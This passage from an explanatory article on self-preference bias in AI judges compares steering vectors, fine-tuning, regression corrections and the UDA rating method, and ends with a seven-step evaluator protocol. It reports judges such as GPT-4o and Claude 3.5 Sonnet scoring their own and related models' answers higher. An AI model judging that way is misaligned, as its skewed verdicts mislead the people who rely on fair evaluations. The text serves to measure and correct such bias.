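Adding a small multiple of this vector while the model judges should push it towards unbiased votes. In another version, an optimisation procedure searched for a vector that made the preferred verdict more likely. The comparison method was fine-tuning, which means training the judge further on examples of the preferred verdicts. The table shows the share of votes that each method changed.

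| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

An ideal method would change every vote in the unjustified column and no others. The 97% alone is weak evidence of success, because a judge that always voted for its rival would score 100% in that column. Such a judge would also reverse every justified vote for itself and keep every correct vote for GPT-3.5. The averaged vectors come close to that pattern, so they may do little more than make the judge vote for the other summary.

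If a judge casts 100 votes for itself and 70 are justified, the optimised steering vector with authors hidden corrects 29 of the unjustified votes but spoils 33 of the justified ones. Fine-tuning corrects 15 and spoils 8, a net improvement. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a commercial judge through an API can't use it.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict is easier, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that this reduces self-preference after controlling for hard questions.

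Choosing a different judge is usually more practical. Mahbub and Feng recommend that no model judge a comparison in which it is also a contestant. Because of family preference and preference leakage, the same rule should cover models from the same family as a contestant and, where known, any model whose answers helped train a contestant.

### Correcting the scores

If no neutral judge is available, an evaluator can try to estimate the bias and subtract it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with human scores and a regression. In simplified form, it is

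judge's score = strictness + b × human score + self bonus + family bonus.

Here b measures how closely the judge follows differences in quality. The self bonus applies only to the judge's own texts, and the family bonus only to texts by related models. In the paper's illustration, b is 0.8, the self bonus is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer with a human score of 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. Subtracting the self bonus from the higher score makes the two equal.

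This method was applied to 5,364 responses by nine models, each rated by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, and the gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the size of the bonus for a judge's own responses.

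The correction depends on accurate human scores. Agreement between the raters averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, although this measure can be misleadingly low when most scores are high. If the raters miss a real advantage in a model's writing, the regression will count it as bias. It will also count a preference for length as self-bias if the judge likes long answers more than people do and writes long answers itself. The self bonus varied between tasks and criteria, so an estimate from summaries may be wrong for open questions.

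An evaluator could estimate a label's average effect in the same way without human scores, because the text stays the same while the label changes. Subtracting that average from the scores would still leave the part of the effect that varies by document.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, correct for self-preference without any human scores. Ten models answered the same prompts and then judged each other's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of Elo ratings, which change after every comparison:

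new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

Normally K is 32, and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. UDA uses a small neural network to set both values for each comparison, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer. For example, if a judge picks an answer much like its own, the network might count the win as 0.7 instead of 1 and lower K to 20. With an expected result of 0.6, the winner would then gain 2 points instead of 12.8.

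The network learns these corrections by moving each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges, which in effect treats a judge's departure from that average as bias. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The plain average of the ten judges did better still, with a correlation of 0.89, so averaging is the better choice for anyone who already has scores from ten judges. UDA makes more sense for improving a single judge after the training is done, although that judge must still write its own answer to every prompt.

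Agreement between judges is also an unreliable sign that a countermeasure works. When Zhang and colleagues removed the features based on the judge's own answer, the ten judges' ratings were slightly closer together than under the full method. But their average correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

UDA and a plain average both depend on the judges having different biases. Suppose three judges from different families each add 0.3 points to their own family's texts, and each family has one contestant. Every contestant gets the bonus from one judge in three, so all the averages rise by 0.1 and the ranking stays the same. If all three judges instead add 0.3 points to any text with a human label, the averages for those texts rise by the full 0.3. If a fourth judge didn't share this preference, UDA would pull that judge's scores towards the others, as if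 that judge were the biased one.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. This could well happen with label bias, since all 13 models in the Queneau experiment favoured passages labelled as human. When no human scores are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using a panel of judges from several model families. This helps counter judges' favouritism towards their own family, but it doesn't remove a preference that every family shares.

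### A protocol for evaluators

1. Delete the authors' names from prompts, filenames and metadata, and put every text in the user's message. This is the only remedy that removes label effects of every size and direction, including those that differ between documents.

2. Use judges with no relative or known student among the contestants. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from their own family almost as much as their own answers.

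3. Show each pair in both orders and allow ties. With ordinary prompts, Singh found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 10.9% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and GPT-5 changed 8.3%.

4. Ask for criteria and evidence in the same call as the verdict, with the texts still in view. Use the explanations to find factual mistakes, not to rule out bias, since judges rarely mention the labels that move them.

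5. Test the judge on about 100 texts with no label, a placebo label and any real names that might slip through. If a name's effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 100 texts will show its average to within about 0.1 points. Look at the individual texts as well, since opposite effects can cancel, as they did in Popov's first study.

6. If the names must stay, show every text under every name and average the scores. Use the averages to compare authors over many texts, and don't rely on them for a verdict on one document.

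7. Have people score a sample of texts by each author on each task, or include questions with known answers. A panel of models can't reveal a bias that all its members share. If the sample shows that a judge still favours its own family, publish the scores both with and without the correction.
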